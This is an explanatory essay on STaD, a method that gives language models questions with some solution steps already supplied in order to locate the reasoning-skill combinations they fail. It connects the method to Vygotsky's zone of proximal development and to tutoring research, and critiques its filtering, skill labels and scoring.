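# Scaffolding as a diagnostic probe: finding which skill combinations language models cannot perform unaided

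## Competence alone and competence with help

In the study of learning, scaffolding is temporary, targeted help with a task that a learner cannot yet do alone. Teachers use it to help the learner improve. Since 2025, a number of researchers have used it to find where a large language model's own reasoning fails. They give the model part of a solution, add more until it answers correctly, and record how much of the solution they had to provide.

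Researchers need such a probe because they usually compare models by benchmark scores, which don't show why a model fails. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Suppose that two models each solve 60 out of 100 school mathematics problems. One might fail only on problems that involve percentages. The other might handle every operation, including percentages, in short problems but fail once a problem needs four operations in a row. Practice with percentages would help only the first model, but both developers see the same score of 60. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, adds the case of a model that has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it in the context of a particular question.

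Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but An and colleagues point out that this text is hard to analyse systematically across a whole benchmark. It may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, so a step that looks flawless does not prove that the model relied on it.

An and colleagues also test each skill by itself, for comparison. This seems more direct, but they warn that it can overestimate a model's ability, because a skill that works in isolation may fail when a question requires other skills too. A better test would keep the whole question and vary the amount of help, an idea long familiar to psychologists who study children.

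### Two children with the same test result

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who worked in the 1920s and early 1930s, objected that his contemporaries' intelligence tests gave children no credit for problems they solved after a leading question or after a teacher had started the solution. In *Mind in Society*, a collection of essays published in English long after his death, Vygotsky (1978) asks the reader to suppose that he examines two ten-year-olds who both test at the level of an eight-year-old. A tester who stopped there would call them equal and expect them to do equally well at school. Vygotsky then helps both children with harder problems by demonstrating a whole solution for the child to repeat, starting one for the child to finish, or asking leading questions. With that help, the first child solves problems at a twelve-year-old's level, while the second gets no further than a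 nine-year-old's.

The zone of proximal development (ZPD) is Vygotsky's name for the distance between the level a child reaches alone and the level the child reaches with adult guidance or with more capable peers. This distance is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

Vygotsky argues that help doesn't spoil the test, because people can imitate only what is already within their reach. A pupil who is stuck on an arithmetic problem may understand the solution as soon as the teacher works through it, but the same pupil wouldn't understand a solution in higher mathematics however often he or she copied it out. This seems right about understanding, but a child could still repeat a complete answer to the problem on the test, so a careful tester holds back at least part of the solution.

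*The Dynamics of the Schoolchild's Mental Development* (Vygotsky, 2011), a translated lecture, presents the same pair of children as a case from Vygotsky's own studies. It also reports experiments in which, with help, one eight-year-old reached the level of ten and another only that of nine. These results contradict a co-worker of the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who granted that children do better with help but held that the gain was fixed, so that every child with a mental age of eight could manage a ten-year-old's problems under guidance. If that were true, assisted testing would be a waste of time, because the assisted result would follow from the unaided one. Similarly, testing language models with help adds information only if models with equal unaided scores need different amounts of it.

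The lecture also contains an early complaint about aggregate scores. Several researchers had found that children who entered school with a high IQ tended to lose some of it over the school years, while those with a low IQ tended to gain. Measurement error alone would produce part of this effect, since extreme scorers drift towards the average on a second test. Vygotsky objected that each IQ band lumped together children with wide and narrow zones, and that regularities computed over such groups "obscured rather than clarified" the real ones. Grouping together the two models that both score 60 creates the same problem.

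For Vygotsky, though, the zone of proximal development was primarily a claim about growth. It covered abilities that were still maturing, the "buds" of development, while unaided success showed the "fruits". A language model does not mature between one test question and the next, so only the comparison between performance with and without help carries over. Whether the model could soon learn to do alone a task it solves with help has to be tested separately.

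### Scaffolding and its withdrawal

The term scaffolding comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* by Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), who studied how a tutor helps young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. Vygotsky never used the word. Stone (1998), in *The Metaphor of Scaffolding*, notes that the 1976 paper made no explicit reference to him and that Courtney Cazden first connected the two ideas in print in 1979. Wood and colleagues describe a tutor who takes control of the parts of the task that exceed the child's ability so that the child can concentrate on the rest. The tutor may do this by catching the child's interest, reducing the number of possible moves, keeping the goal in view, pointing out the features that matter, limiting frustration or demonstrating a solution. A language model needs no help with boredom or frustration. Reducing the possible moves is the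 closest to what probes for models do, since a model that is given the first steps has fewer left to get wrong.

Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, reviewed a decade of later research and identified three features of scaffolding. The teacher fits help to the learner's present understanding (contingency) and gradually withdraws it (fading), which passes responsibility for the task to the learner (transfer of responsibility). They also concluded that the main challenge for research on scaffolding was measuring it.

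Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, the text of a keynote address that he gave in 2002, describes contingency in enough detail to apply. He ranks a tutor's interventions on five levels:

1. a general remark, such as "You have a go";
2. a specific verbal suggestion, such as to look for the next biggest blocks;
3. the same with a gesture, so that the child no longer has to search;
4. a choice between two alternatives, which all but settles the next action;
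5. a demonstration of the action.

The tutor offers more help immediately if the learner fails, and less help next time if the learner succeeds. In Wood's view, a good tutor treats each move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs, and the learner's next action tests it.

Stone describes a 1978 study in which Wood and two colleagues tested this rule on 32 three-year-olds, in four groups of eight. In one group, the adult raised or lowered the level of help according to how the child had managed the previous piece. In another, the adult demonstrated everything, and in a third, the adult switched between extremes of help regardless of what the child did. The children whose help had been adjusted to their progress did best when they later put the puzzle together alone. But nobody had checked what the children could do beforehand, so Stone calls the results ambiguous.

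Fading, the gradual removal of support, distinguishes scaffolding from other kinds of help. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argues that support which is never removed is distributed intelligence, in which person and tool accomplish the activity together and it may be meaningless to ask whether the person could do it without the tool. Pea was writing about pupils and educational software, but his criterion also separates two senses of "scaffold" that are easy to confuse in writing about AI. An agent scaffold is the software that developers wrap around a model so that it can act. It includes tools to call, a memory, and a loop that returns the results to the model until the job is done. Developers build it to get work out of the model and don't plan to remove it, so it has little in common with a tutor's help beyond the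 metaphor.

Scaffolding as a probe only partly meets the educational definition. The tester varies the help and compares the result with unaided performance, but the model learns nothing from one version of a question to the next, so there is no growing competence that would let the tester withdraw the help. An and colleagues accept this. They adapt the idea to locate failures, and they do not take a higher score under scaffolding to mean that the model is more capable.

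### Counting the hints

Wood describes a thought experiment that uses tutoring as a form of measurement. A tutor who always gives exactly the help the learner needs works with two children, one quick and one struggling. An observer who watched only the tutor could tell how much harder the task was for the second child.

For *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 157 eighth-graders in South Korea an AI writing assistant for six weeks of English classes. The assistant raised the pupils' baseline performance, which made it harder for teachers to spot the ones who were struggling. This finding is only suggestive, because it rests largely on three 45-minute lessons that one of the researchers observed. But the mechanism is clear, since a teacher who sees only the finished sentences cannot tell how much of them the pupil supplied.

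In dynamic assessment, the tester helps the learner and records the help given. The most relevant form here is the graduated prompts method of the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown. Pea writes that their work was inspired by Vygotsky and the clinical psychologist Reuven Feuerstein. The tester gives a prepared series of hints, from vague to explicit, until the learner succeeds, and uses the number of hints as the measurement.

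Suppose a pupil is told that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and that she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The pupil has to work out how much she earns a day. A tester who followed Campione and Brown might first ask whether Janet sells all her eggs, then suggest working out how many she uses, then reveal that she uses seven, and finally that nine remain. An ordinary test would give zero both to a pupil who needs only the first hint and to one who needs all four, whereas this method tells them apart.

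Wood's tutor improvises, moving up and down the scale of help. Graduated prompts run in one direction, and every learner gets the same ones in the same order. The help fits each learner less closely, but the results are easier to compare because any two learners who needed two hints got the same two. The number of hints is still a rough measure. The step from the first hint to the second may be far smaller than the step from the second to the third, so needing four hints instead of two doesn't mean a pupil is twice as weak.

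A fixed series of hints also assumes a particular route to the answer. Wood designed the block pyramid task himself, but after he and Heather Wood had worked with more than 600 children on it, new children still surprised them, some by building from the corners outwards. A hint written for one route may be useless to a learner who has taken another. The tester will then record that the learner needs more help, when part of the fault lies in the hint.

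### From one problem to a skill combination

The egg problem can also illustrate the units that a probe for language models records. A sub-task is one reasoning step of a question. This question has three: add three and four to find the eggs used, subtract the seven from 16 to find the eggs for sale, and multiply the nine by two to get $18. A skill is a label shared by similar sub-tasks from different questions. Subtracting the eggs used from the eggs laid resembles subtracting the money spent from a week's wages, and both might fall under "sequential quantity tracking", one of the skills that An and colleagues list for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. A skill combination is the set or sequence of skills that one question requires. With the simplest labels, the combination for the egg problem is addition, subtraction and multiplication, in that order.

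An and colleagues use this problem to explain their approach. They imagine a model that gets it wrong unaided, and still gets it wrong when told how many eggs Janet uses, but answers $18 when also told how many are left to sell. They conclude that the model can multiply but cannot carry out the subtraction in combination with the multiplication, and they call this kind of weakness a compositional skill gap. The conclusion about multiplication is well founded, since the model did that step itself. The conclusion about combination goes further than three answers allow, because a model that subtracts badly whether or not a multiplication follows would give the same answers.

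STaD (Scaffolded Task Design) applies this procedure to entire benchmarks. It splits each question into sub-tasks and produces versions of the question with more and more of the first steps already solved. The help a model needs is measured by the smallest number of solved steps that lets it answer correctly, and the skills those steps require are the candidates for what went wrong.

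## Building the scaffolded questions

STaD starts with only a benchmark's questions and their correct answers, and language models do the rest. A teacher model writes the help, a judge model decides whether two answers match, and a target model is the one being diagnosed. An and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the teacher. Llama-3.3-70B judged the teacher's answers while the questions were being built, and Mistral-Large later judged the targets' answers. The six targets each have two to eight billion parameters, compared with about 120 billion for the teacher.

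### From one question to three variations

In the first stage, the teacher receives a question *q* and returns a sequence of K sub-tasks, *s*₁ to *s*K, the last of which produces the final answer. Under the prompt's instructions, each sub-task should contain a single operation with a concrete result, and together the sub-tasks should cover the whole question without overlapping. They describe what to do without giving the result. In the second stage, the teacher works through the sub-tasks in order and returns an intermediate answer for each, *sa*₁ to *sa*K.

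An and colleagues use a question about flipping a house as a worked example in their prompts. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, the value of the house rises by 150%, and the question asks for his profit. The expected answer is $70,000. Here K is 4:

1. Add the purchase price and the repairs to get the total spending: $130,000.
2. Calculate the increase in value, 150% of $80,000: $120,000.
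3. Add the increase to the original value: $200,000.
4. Subtract the total spending from the new value: $70,000.

The third stage turns these steps into help. For each *j* from 1 to K−1, the teacher rewrites the question so that the first *j* steps are already solved. In An and colleagues' notation, the scaffolded variation is *q*(*j*) = *g*(*q*, {(*s*₁, *sa*₁), …, (*s*j, *sa*j)}), where *g* is the rewriting. The series stops at K−1 because step K would give away the answer. Four sub-tasks therefore yield three variations:

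- **Original:** Josh wants to flip a house. He buys one for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises its value by 150%. How much profit does he make?
- **j = 1:** Josh wants to flip a house. He buys one for $80,000 and spends $130,000 in total on the house and its repairs, which raises its value by 150%. How much profit does he make?
- **j = 2:** Josh wants to flip a house. He spends $130,000 in total on the house and its repairs, which raises its value by $120,000. The house was originally worth $80,000. How much profit does he make?
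- **j = 3:** Josh wants to flip a house. He spends $130,000 in total on the house and its repairs, and it is now worth $200,000. How much profit does he make?

An and colleagues print the wording only for j = 2, and theirs differs slightly from the one here. The versions for j = 1 and j = 3 follow the same instructions, under which the teacher keeps the original wording wherever the solved steps don't affect it.

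When rewriting the question, the teacher has to keep every figure that a later step still needs. For example, the $80,000 must stay until the new value of the house replaces it. If the teacher dropped it at j = 1, when the total spending seems to make it redundant, the question would be unsolvable.

The target model gets each variation as a fresh, self-contained question, with no record of its earlier attempts.

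### What a solved step gives away

The variation for j = 2 supplies the result of a multiplication and also settles which base the 150% rise applies to. In the original question, the base could be either the $80,000 Josh paid for the house or the $130,000 he spent in total. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses the term "semantic ambiguity" for questions with several valid readings, each of which leads to an answer. In an example from *Process In-Context Learning* (2026), a model goes wrong at this step. The model multiplies $130,000 by 1.5, takes the result as the new value of the house, subtracts the $130,000 and reports a profit of $65,000.

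Both calculations are correct, and the mistake comes from how the model read the sentence. Suppose a target makes the same mistake on the original question and at j = 1, but succeeds once it is told that the value rose by $120,000 from $80,000. The probe will record that this target needed help calculating a percentage, when it actually needed help understanding the question.

Some variations give away the answer. The questions in ToT Arithmetic, a benchmark of problems about dates, durations and schedules, require the answer in JSON, a structured text format, and the teacher treats the formatting as a separate sub-task. Step K then only formats the answer that step K−1 produced. In one of their prompts, An and colleagues extend the house question in this way, to five sub-tasks. The variation for j = 4 would state that Josh made a profit of $70,000 and then include the question of how much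 profit he made. Success at that level shows only that the target can copy a number into a template. Such cases are common because the three most frequent skill combinations in ToT Arithmetic all end with the JSON step.

The number of steps also depends on how finely the teacher splits the problem. An and colleagues introduce their method with a three-step version of the problem about Janet's eggs, but an appendix splits the same problem into five: state that the ducks lay 16 eggs, subtract the three for breakfast, subtract the four for muffins, find how many are left, and multiply by $2. The first of these results is already in the question, and the fourth repeats the third. If a target succeeds only when the question states that nine eggs remain, its minimum scaffolding level (k), the number of solved steps it needs, is 2 under the three-step split. Under the five-step split, the same weakness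 gives a k of 4, or 3 if the teacher's third step already states the nine.

A target may take a route that the teacher didn't expect, like the children who built Wood's pyramid from the corners. Another example in the prompts asks how long Sarah needs for 12 puzzles if two take her 15 minutes and 36 seconds. The suggested first step is to find the time for one puzzle. A model that multiplies the time for two puzzles by six doesn't use that number, so supplying it helps very little. An and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have several valid decompositions and that a different one might produce different findings.

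### Checking the decompositions

An and colleagues report two measures of decomposition quality. Redundancy is the share of intermediate answers that duplicate one another, like the two nines in the egg problem. Coverage is how often Claude Opus 4.6 could reach the correct result when given the steps and intermediate answers but not the original question or the final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the marking.

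| Benchmark | Questions before filtering | Questions after filtering | Average sub-tasks (range) | Redundancy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic | 1,850 | 1,448 | 4.59 (2–6) | 8.29% | 99.09% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,176 | 3.92 (2–7) | 4.21% | 87.52% |
| Math-Hard | 1,324 | 773 | 5.48 (2–6) | 6.03% | 99.31% |

These figures are good, but the 99% coverage on ToT Arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because whenever the last step is JSON formatting, the intermediate answers already include the solution. The redundancy measure also misses steps that only repeat the question, such as stating that the ducks lay 16 eggs.

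Another limitation is that the prompt allows the teacher at most six sub-tasks per question. The average for Math-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is 5.48, so at least 48% of its questions must have exactly six. Some of these presumably needed more, in which case the teacher combined several operations into a single sub-task, making it harder to tell which operation caused a target to fail there.

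The fourth stage, verification, determines which questions stay in the dataset. The teacher answers every variation it wrote, and the judge compares each answer with the benchmark's. The score *c*j is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An and colleagues keep a question only if *c*j is 1 at every level from 1 to K−1, so one failure removes the question and all its variations. They reason that a wrong intermediate answer puts false information into the text, making the teacher unlikely to reach the correct final answer every time.

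But this tests only final answers, and a capable teacher can reach the right answer by ignoring a wrong value. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, measured how often models do that. They gave 13 models 100 GSM8K problems, each with the first steps of a solution, once correct and once with a false equation such as 3 + 4 = 8. Most of the large models lost little accuracy. Llama 4 Scout fell from 99% to 94%, and Qwen3 235B from 99% to 96%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of STaD's six targets, fell from 96% to 61%.

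In one example, the partial solution gives 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash flagged this as a typo, calculated 33 and reached the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, given a different problem with 42 + 14 worked out as 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

If the teacher in STaD behaves like the larger models, it can approve a variation containing a false number, which then misleads a small target. The target seems to need more help, even though the help caused its failure. Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't test GPT-OSS-120B, so their results don't show how often it would overlook a false number.

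The problem may be smaller in STaD than in their experiment, because their models were given the complete original problem alongside the false equation and could recalculate from it. STaD's rewriting removes many of the original figures. If the variation for j = 3 gave the new value of the house as $210,000, the teacher would have no purchase price or percentage to correct it with. It could reach $70,000 only by luck or by having memorized the answer, which is possible with a benchmark as widely published as GSM8K.

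Requiring the teacher to pass at every level also helps catch errors, though it helps more with early steps than with late ones. An error in the first step can appear in all K−1 variations, so the teacher would have to pass despite it each time, whereas an error in step K−1 appears only in the last variation and has to go undetected only once.

The coverage test is a useful second check because Opus 4.6 never saw the question and so couldn't use the original data to correct a wrong value. The 99% on Math-Hard suggests that few of its decompositions lead to a wrong result. On GSM8K, the test failed for one question in eight. Some of those failures may come from wrong values and others from steps that left out a figure from the question. An and colleagues don't separate the two, but a manual review of a few dozen failures would have shown how common each was.

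### Which questions drop out

Verification removed 22% of the questions in ToT Arithmetic, 11% in GSM8K and 42% in Math-Hard. To see whether this changed the difficulty of the benchmarks, An and colleagues compared the accuracy of one target model, Granite 3.3 8B, on the original and filtered sets. Its accuracy was higher on the filtered sets, by 2.29 percentage points on ToT Arithmetic, 2.39 on GSM8K and 9.81 on Math-Hard, where it rose from 36.63% to 46.44%.

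The two small differences hide most of the filter's effect. The filtered questions make up most of the original set, so the scores on the two sets are bound to be close whenever the filter removes little. An and colleagues' counts allow a more informative comparison between the questions that stayed and those that dropped out. On Math-Hard, Granite 8B solved 359 of the 773 questions that stayed (46%) and 126 of the 551 that dropped out (23%). The corresponding figures are 91% and 69% on GSM8K, and 32% and 22% on ToT Arithmetic.

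On all three benchmarks, the filter removed questions that were harder for this target than the ones it kept, and the gap is nearly as wide on GSM8K as on Math-Hard. GSM8K's overall score changed less because the filter removed fewer of its questions.

An and colleagues explain this in two ways. In their appendix, they suggest that the removed questions were ambiguous or noisy "rather than systematically harder or easier". In their discussion of limitations, they concede that the remaining Math-Hard questions may be easier than average. Granite's scores alone can't show which explanation is right, since a model will also do badly on questions with unclear wording or a faulty answer key. On Math-Hard, though, difficulty must be part of the explanation, because a question is kept only if the teacher can solve it several times. A small target would probably also need a lot of help on questions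 that a 120-billion-parameter teacher fails to solve, so the dataset provides the least information about the hardest problems.

An and colleagues also compared the subject matter of the questions before and after filtering. They sorted the questions into 40 groups by meaning and correlated each group's share of the benchmark before filtering with its share afterward. The correlation was 0.99 for ToT Arithmetic, 0.89 for GSM8K and 0.68 for Math-Hard. Filtering therefore removed some kinds of Math-Hard problems much more than others, so a count of the most common failures on that benchmark partly reflects which kinds the teacher could handle.

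### Turning sub-tasks into skills

So far, every sub-task belongs to a single question. To describe a model's skills, An and colleagues need labels that many questions share. They first convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places questions with similar meanings close together. They then group the questions using agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the nearest groups until a chosen number of clusters remains. The question closest to the centre of each cluster represents it. The teacher uses these representative questions to write a list of skills, then assigns each sub-task in the benchmark to one skill on the list.

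The clustering applies to whole questions and serves only to pick a varied sample for the teacher. The teacher defines the skills and identifies which sub-tasks are examples of them. The resulting skills vary widely in breadth. The 20 skills listed for Math-Hard include "Multi-step arithmetic with integers and fractions", which could appear in almost any problem, and "Rayleigh quotient and eigenvalue maximization", a linear algebra technique that few problems can require.

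To choose the length of the skill list, An and colleagues tried 20 settings for each benchmark, combining 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 clusters with 5, 10, 20 or 40 skills. For each setting, they looked at how evenly the sub-tasks were spread over the skills, how many sub-tasks fitted none of the skills, how similar the skills were to one another, and whether the labels seemed too broad or narrow. They chose 40 clusters for all three benchmarks, with 20 skills for ToT Arithmetic and Math-Hard and 40 for GSM8K.

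One of their examples shows how much depends on this choice. Brandon is free from 11 to 12:30 and from 2:30 to 4:30, and Levi from 9 to 11:30 and from 4:30 to 5. The question asks how many 30-minute meetings they could hold, starting on the hour or half hour. The answer is one, at 11. With 40 clusters, the teacher labelled the four sub-tasks as follows (some labels shortened):

| Sub-task | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills | 40 skills |
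|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find when both are free | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slot enumeration | Overlap of time intervals | Finding overlapping free intervals |
| Find the possible slots | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slot enumeration | Discrete slot counting | Counting feasible meeting slots |
| Count the slots | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slot enumeration | Discrete slot counting | Counting feasible meeting slots |
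| Format the answer as JSON | JSON reporting | Scheduling slot enumeration | JSON output | Formatting results as JSON |

Suppose a target model answers correctly only when the first two steps are solved for it. An and colleagues count a repeated label once, so with a list of five skills they would record a failure of one skill, duration arithmetic. With ten, they would also record one skill, slot enumeration. With 20, they would record a combination of two skills, finding an overlap and counting slots. The recorded failure changes with the skill list even though the model's answers are the same in all three cases.

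An and colleagues reject the shorter skill lists as too coarse, which seems right, since with ten skills the teacher classified JSON formatting under slot enumeration. Increasing the list from 20 to 40 skills does not change the pattern in this example, and on ToT Arithmetic it produces several near-duplicate labels.

An and colleagues' criteria don't cover whether a label corresponds to a real ability. If it does, a model that fails one sub-task with that label should be more likely to fail others with it. They don't report testing this, or comparing their labels with ones assigned by people. Until someone tests it, it is safer to read the labels as descriptions of what the steps are about than as names for separate abilities inside the model.

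### Replacing the teacher

One model splits the questions, solves the steps and names the skills, so the findings might reflect its habits more than the targets' weaknesses. To test this, An and colleagues rebuilt the ToT Arithmetic questions with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. They then compared each target's five most frequent bottleneck sets under the two teachers. A bottleneck set is the skills of the steps that a target needed before it succeeded. On average, 3.7 of the five sets appeared under both teachers. All five matched for Granite 8B, but only three matched for each of three other targets. An and colleagues conclude that the bottlenecks are "true skill gaps" and not quirks of one teacher.

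The average overlap of 3.7 out of five is high partly because different targets' lists also resemble one another. Under GPT-OSS-120B alone, any two targets share an average of 3.4 of their top five entries. A fairer baseline compares one target's list under GPT-OSS-120B with a different target's list under Opus 4.6. For these mismatched pairs, the average overlap in An and colleagues' lists is 3.1, so matching the target adds only about half an entry. Llama 8B's list under GPT-OSS-120B shares three entries with its own list under Opus 4.6 but all five with Granite 2B's.

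The second teacher's results confirm fairly well which parts of ToT Arithmetic give small models trouble. They support the individual profiles much less strongly, and those profiles are the reason for running the probe on each model separately. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation, since the teacher ran with a little randomness (a temperature of 0.2) and might split some questions differently on a second run. An and colleagues could measure this variation by running GPT-OSS-120B twice.

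They play down the remaining differences because the mismatched entries involve closely related skills. In one of their examples, one list has "Discrete" where the other has "Overlap/Discrete". The first means that a target needed help with counting slots, and the second that it also needed help with finding the overlap. This difference matters for STaD, though it would be minor for most purposes, because STaD aims to distinguish a skill that fails by itself from one that fails in combination, and here the result depends on which teacher is used.

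## Scoring the answers, and what six models showed

The target model first answers the original version of each question, and the judge compares its answer with the benchmark's. A correct answer ends the test for that question. After a wrong answer, the target tries every scaffolded variation from j = 1 to j = K−1, and the judge scores each answer 1 or 0.

### The minimum scaffolding level

An and colleagues turn these marks into one number per question, the minimum scaffolding level:

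*k* = min { *j* : Cons(*p̂*(*j*), *a*) = 1 and Cons(*p̂*(*l*), *a*) = 0 for every *l* < *j* }

Here *p̂*(*j*) is the target's answer when the first *j* steps are already solved, *a* is the correct answer, and Cons is the judge's mark. k is the smallest number of solved steps with which the target answers correctly, so it is 0 if the target solves the original question unaided. If the target fails every variation, including the one that leaves only the last step unsolved, An and colleagues set k to −1 and call the question intractable. The −1 is only a label, and including it in an average would make a model that always fails look better than one that needs a little help.

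The question about flipping a house has three variations. A target that fails the original and j = 1 but succeeds at j = 2 and j = 3 gets a k of 2. A target with the same results except for a failure at j = 3 also gets a k of 2, because the formula ignores everything after the first success. That later failure would be odd if the target needed only two solved steps, and it suggests that the success at j = 2 was partly luck. An and colleagues ran all the variations, so they could estimate how noisy k is with little extra work by counting these later failures, but they don't report such an estimate.

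An and colleagues imagine a case in which the target reaches $18 on the problem about Janet's eggs only when the question states both that she uses seven of the 16 eggs and that nine remain. The target still fails if the question leaves out that nine remain, so they trace the failure to the subtraction and conclude that the target cannot combine the subtraction with the multiplication unaided.

For this target, k is 2 and the bottleneck set, the skills of the steps that the tester had to supply, is addition and subtraction. An and colleagues define this set as "the smallest set of reasoning steps that must be externally supported". But addition doesn't belong in it, and is there only because the tester supplied it first. A target that can't get from 16 and seven to $18 would fail the original problem even if it added perfectly, so nothing in its answers suggests that it has trouble adding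 three and four.

### Six small models on three benchmarks

An and colleagues tested two models from each of three families: Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters), Llama (3.2 with 3 billion and 3.1 with 8 billion), and IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 and 8 billion). All six are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. The models used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so each should give the same answer to the same text every time. One run per question therefore seemed enough.

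This makes the results repeatable, but a small change in wording can still change an answer from wrong to right. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also look for the smallest amount of help that works, but they give each model eight attempts at every level. Their models range from 8 to 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 28.4% of its unaided attempts but solved 40.4% of the problems at least once. Evidently, a model solves many problems only some of the time, and a single run records each of these as either a success or a failure.

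On the filtered questions, unaided accuracy ranged from 78.4% to 93.62% on GSM8K, from 18.16% to 46.12% on ToT Arithmetic, and from 25.36% to 46.44% on Math-Hard. Help made a large difference on the two harder benchmarks. On ToT Arithmetic, Granite 8B solved 470 of the 1,448 questions unaided and at least 616 more with some of the steps supplied, for a total of at least three quarters of the set.

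An and colleagues ran a control experiment with Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and Granite 8B to test whether these gains came from the supplied numbers or just from the new wording. They took 1,669 cases in which one of these targets had failed a ToT question and then solved it with help, and replaced each supplied value in the version that had worked with a placeholder such as "[VALUE]". Qwen then solved only 7.6% of its cases, Llama 14.4% and Granite 13.3%.

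The supplied values clearly matter, but the experiment overstates their effect. STaD's rewriting removes original figures that the solved steps make unnecessary, so replacing the supplied values with placeholders can make a question unsolvable. For example, the last variation of the house question would state that Josh spends [VALUE] in total and that the house is now worth [VALUE], which isn't enough to work out his profit. A fairer control would reword the original question without solving any of it, and count how many failures turn into successes.

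The experiment produced few successes, but in almost 200 cases a target that had failed the original question got it right after a rewrite that gave it no new numbers. A target can try up to five variations and needs only one success, so some of the k values above 0 probably come from a lucky change of wording.

### The most frequent bottlenecks

The table shows how many ToT questions had each bottleneck set for each target. It covers six of the most common sets. "Parsing" means extracting dates, times and durations from the text, and "overlap" means finding when several people are free.

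| Bottleneck set | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Granite 2B | Granite 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, slot counting | 56 | 49 | 58 | 59 | 66 | 59 |
| Parsing | 43 | 52 | 42 | 44 | 30 | 59 |
| Parsing, calendar arithmetic | 39 | 30 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 50 |
| Unit conversion, duration arithmetic | 30 | 17 | 36 | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| Calendar arithmetic | 26 | 40 | 28 | 38 | 34 | 36 |
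| Unit conversion | 45 | 48 | 10 | 19 | 16 | 49 |

The most interesting differences are in the two rows with unit conversion. Both Qwen models and Granite 8B often needed help only with unit conversion. That was rarely enough for the two Llama models and Granite 2B, which usually needed help with the duration arithmetic as well. The overlap row varies much less across models, so it is better evidence about scheduling questions than about any one model.

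These counts depend on what the benchmark contains. The most common skill combination in ToT Arithmetic, which 65 questions share, is a scheduling problem with two overlap steps and two slot-counting steps. If the benchmark had fewer scheduling problems, that bottleneck would rank lower even if the models were the same. To compare skills fairly, one would divide each bottleneck's count by the number of questions in which it could have occurred.

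On GSM8K, the most frequent bottlenecks were using unit rates to compute totals (7 to 35 questions, depending on the model), extracting quantities from the text (10 to 22) and sequential quantity tracking (7 to 21). On Math-Hard, translating word problems into algebra was the most frequent bottleneck for every model (41 to 63), followed by combinatorial counting (20 to 29) and multi-step arithmetic (17 to 29).

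An and colleagues conclude that failures "stem from early breakdowns in coordinating multiple skills". This fits ToT Arithmetic fairly well, because in their full list sets of two or more skills outnumber single skills for all six models, but it fits GSM8K badly. Granite 8B failed 103 GSM8K questions, and on at least 56 of them it needed help with only one skill. That skill may have occurred in several steps, since repeated labels count once, but it is hard to see these cases as failures to coordinate different skills.

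### Why early skills appear so often

STaD always starts its help at step 1, so the first step's skill is in every bottleneck set. Suppose a target parses dates perfectly but cannot do calendar arithmetic, and 100 questions require parsing, then calendar arithmetic, then conversion to another date format. The target will need the first two steps on all 100 questions, so STaD will record 100 bottlenecks of "parsing, calendar arithmetic". Counting how often each skill appears would then make parsing look as troublesome as calendar arithmetic.

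When k is 1, there is better reason to include the skill, because supplying that step alone was enough. When k is 2 or more, the set includes the first skill whether or not the target could perform it unaided. Later skills have fewer chances to appear, since they enter a set only if the target failed even when given all the earlier steps.

The results show the pattern this would produce. Parsing on ToT Arithmetic, extracting quantities on GSM8K and translating word problems on Math-Hard are among the most frequent bottlenecks on their benchmarks, and all three are ways of reading the question, which normally comes first. Small models may well be bad at reading questions, but the scoring rule also makes that finding more likely.

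The last step has the opposite problem, because STaD never supplies it. Its skill can enter a bottleneck set only if an earlier step has the same label. On ToT Arithmetic, the last step is often to format the answer as JSON, and the full list of common bottlenecks has no JSON entry. Yet Llama 3B got only 38% of the JSON steps right when An and colleagues tested them in isolation. A target model that cannot produce the format will fail the original question and every variation, and STaD will record the question as intractable without linking it to a skill.

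*Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, gives another reason not to assume that models' difficulties start at the beginning of a solution. It also gives models increasingly long opening portions of a solution, and it samples each model eight times per condition. Its solutions are much longer, with 7 to 17 steps in the groups analysed. The largest gains came in the middle, where steps tend to combine several earlier results. A bottleneck set for such a problem would include every skill from the first step to the middle one, although most of the gain came at the end of that range.

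An and colleagues reply that their aim was to show how skills interact, not to isolate single-skill failures. They argue that cumulative help captures dependencies and the spread of errors from one step to the next, which isolated tests miss. In return, they accept "less direct attribution to individual sub-skills."

This is a reasonable defence of k, which measures how far into a solution the help had to go, but a weaker one of the bottleneck lists, which name skills. It also doesn't explain how cumulative help would reveal an interaction between skills. In the paper's main example, Qwen 7B's success rate on ToT Arithmetic was 22% with the overlap steps supplied and 44% with slot counting supplied too. But the second kind of help includes the first and leaves less work to do, and a model that was simply bad at counting slots would improve in the same way. The comparison therefore needs a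 baseline for the success rates that unrelated failures would produce.

### Supplying any subset of the steps

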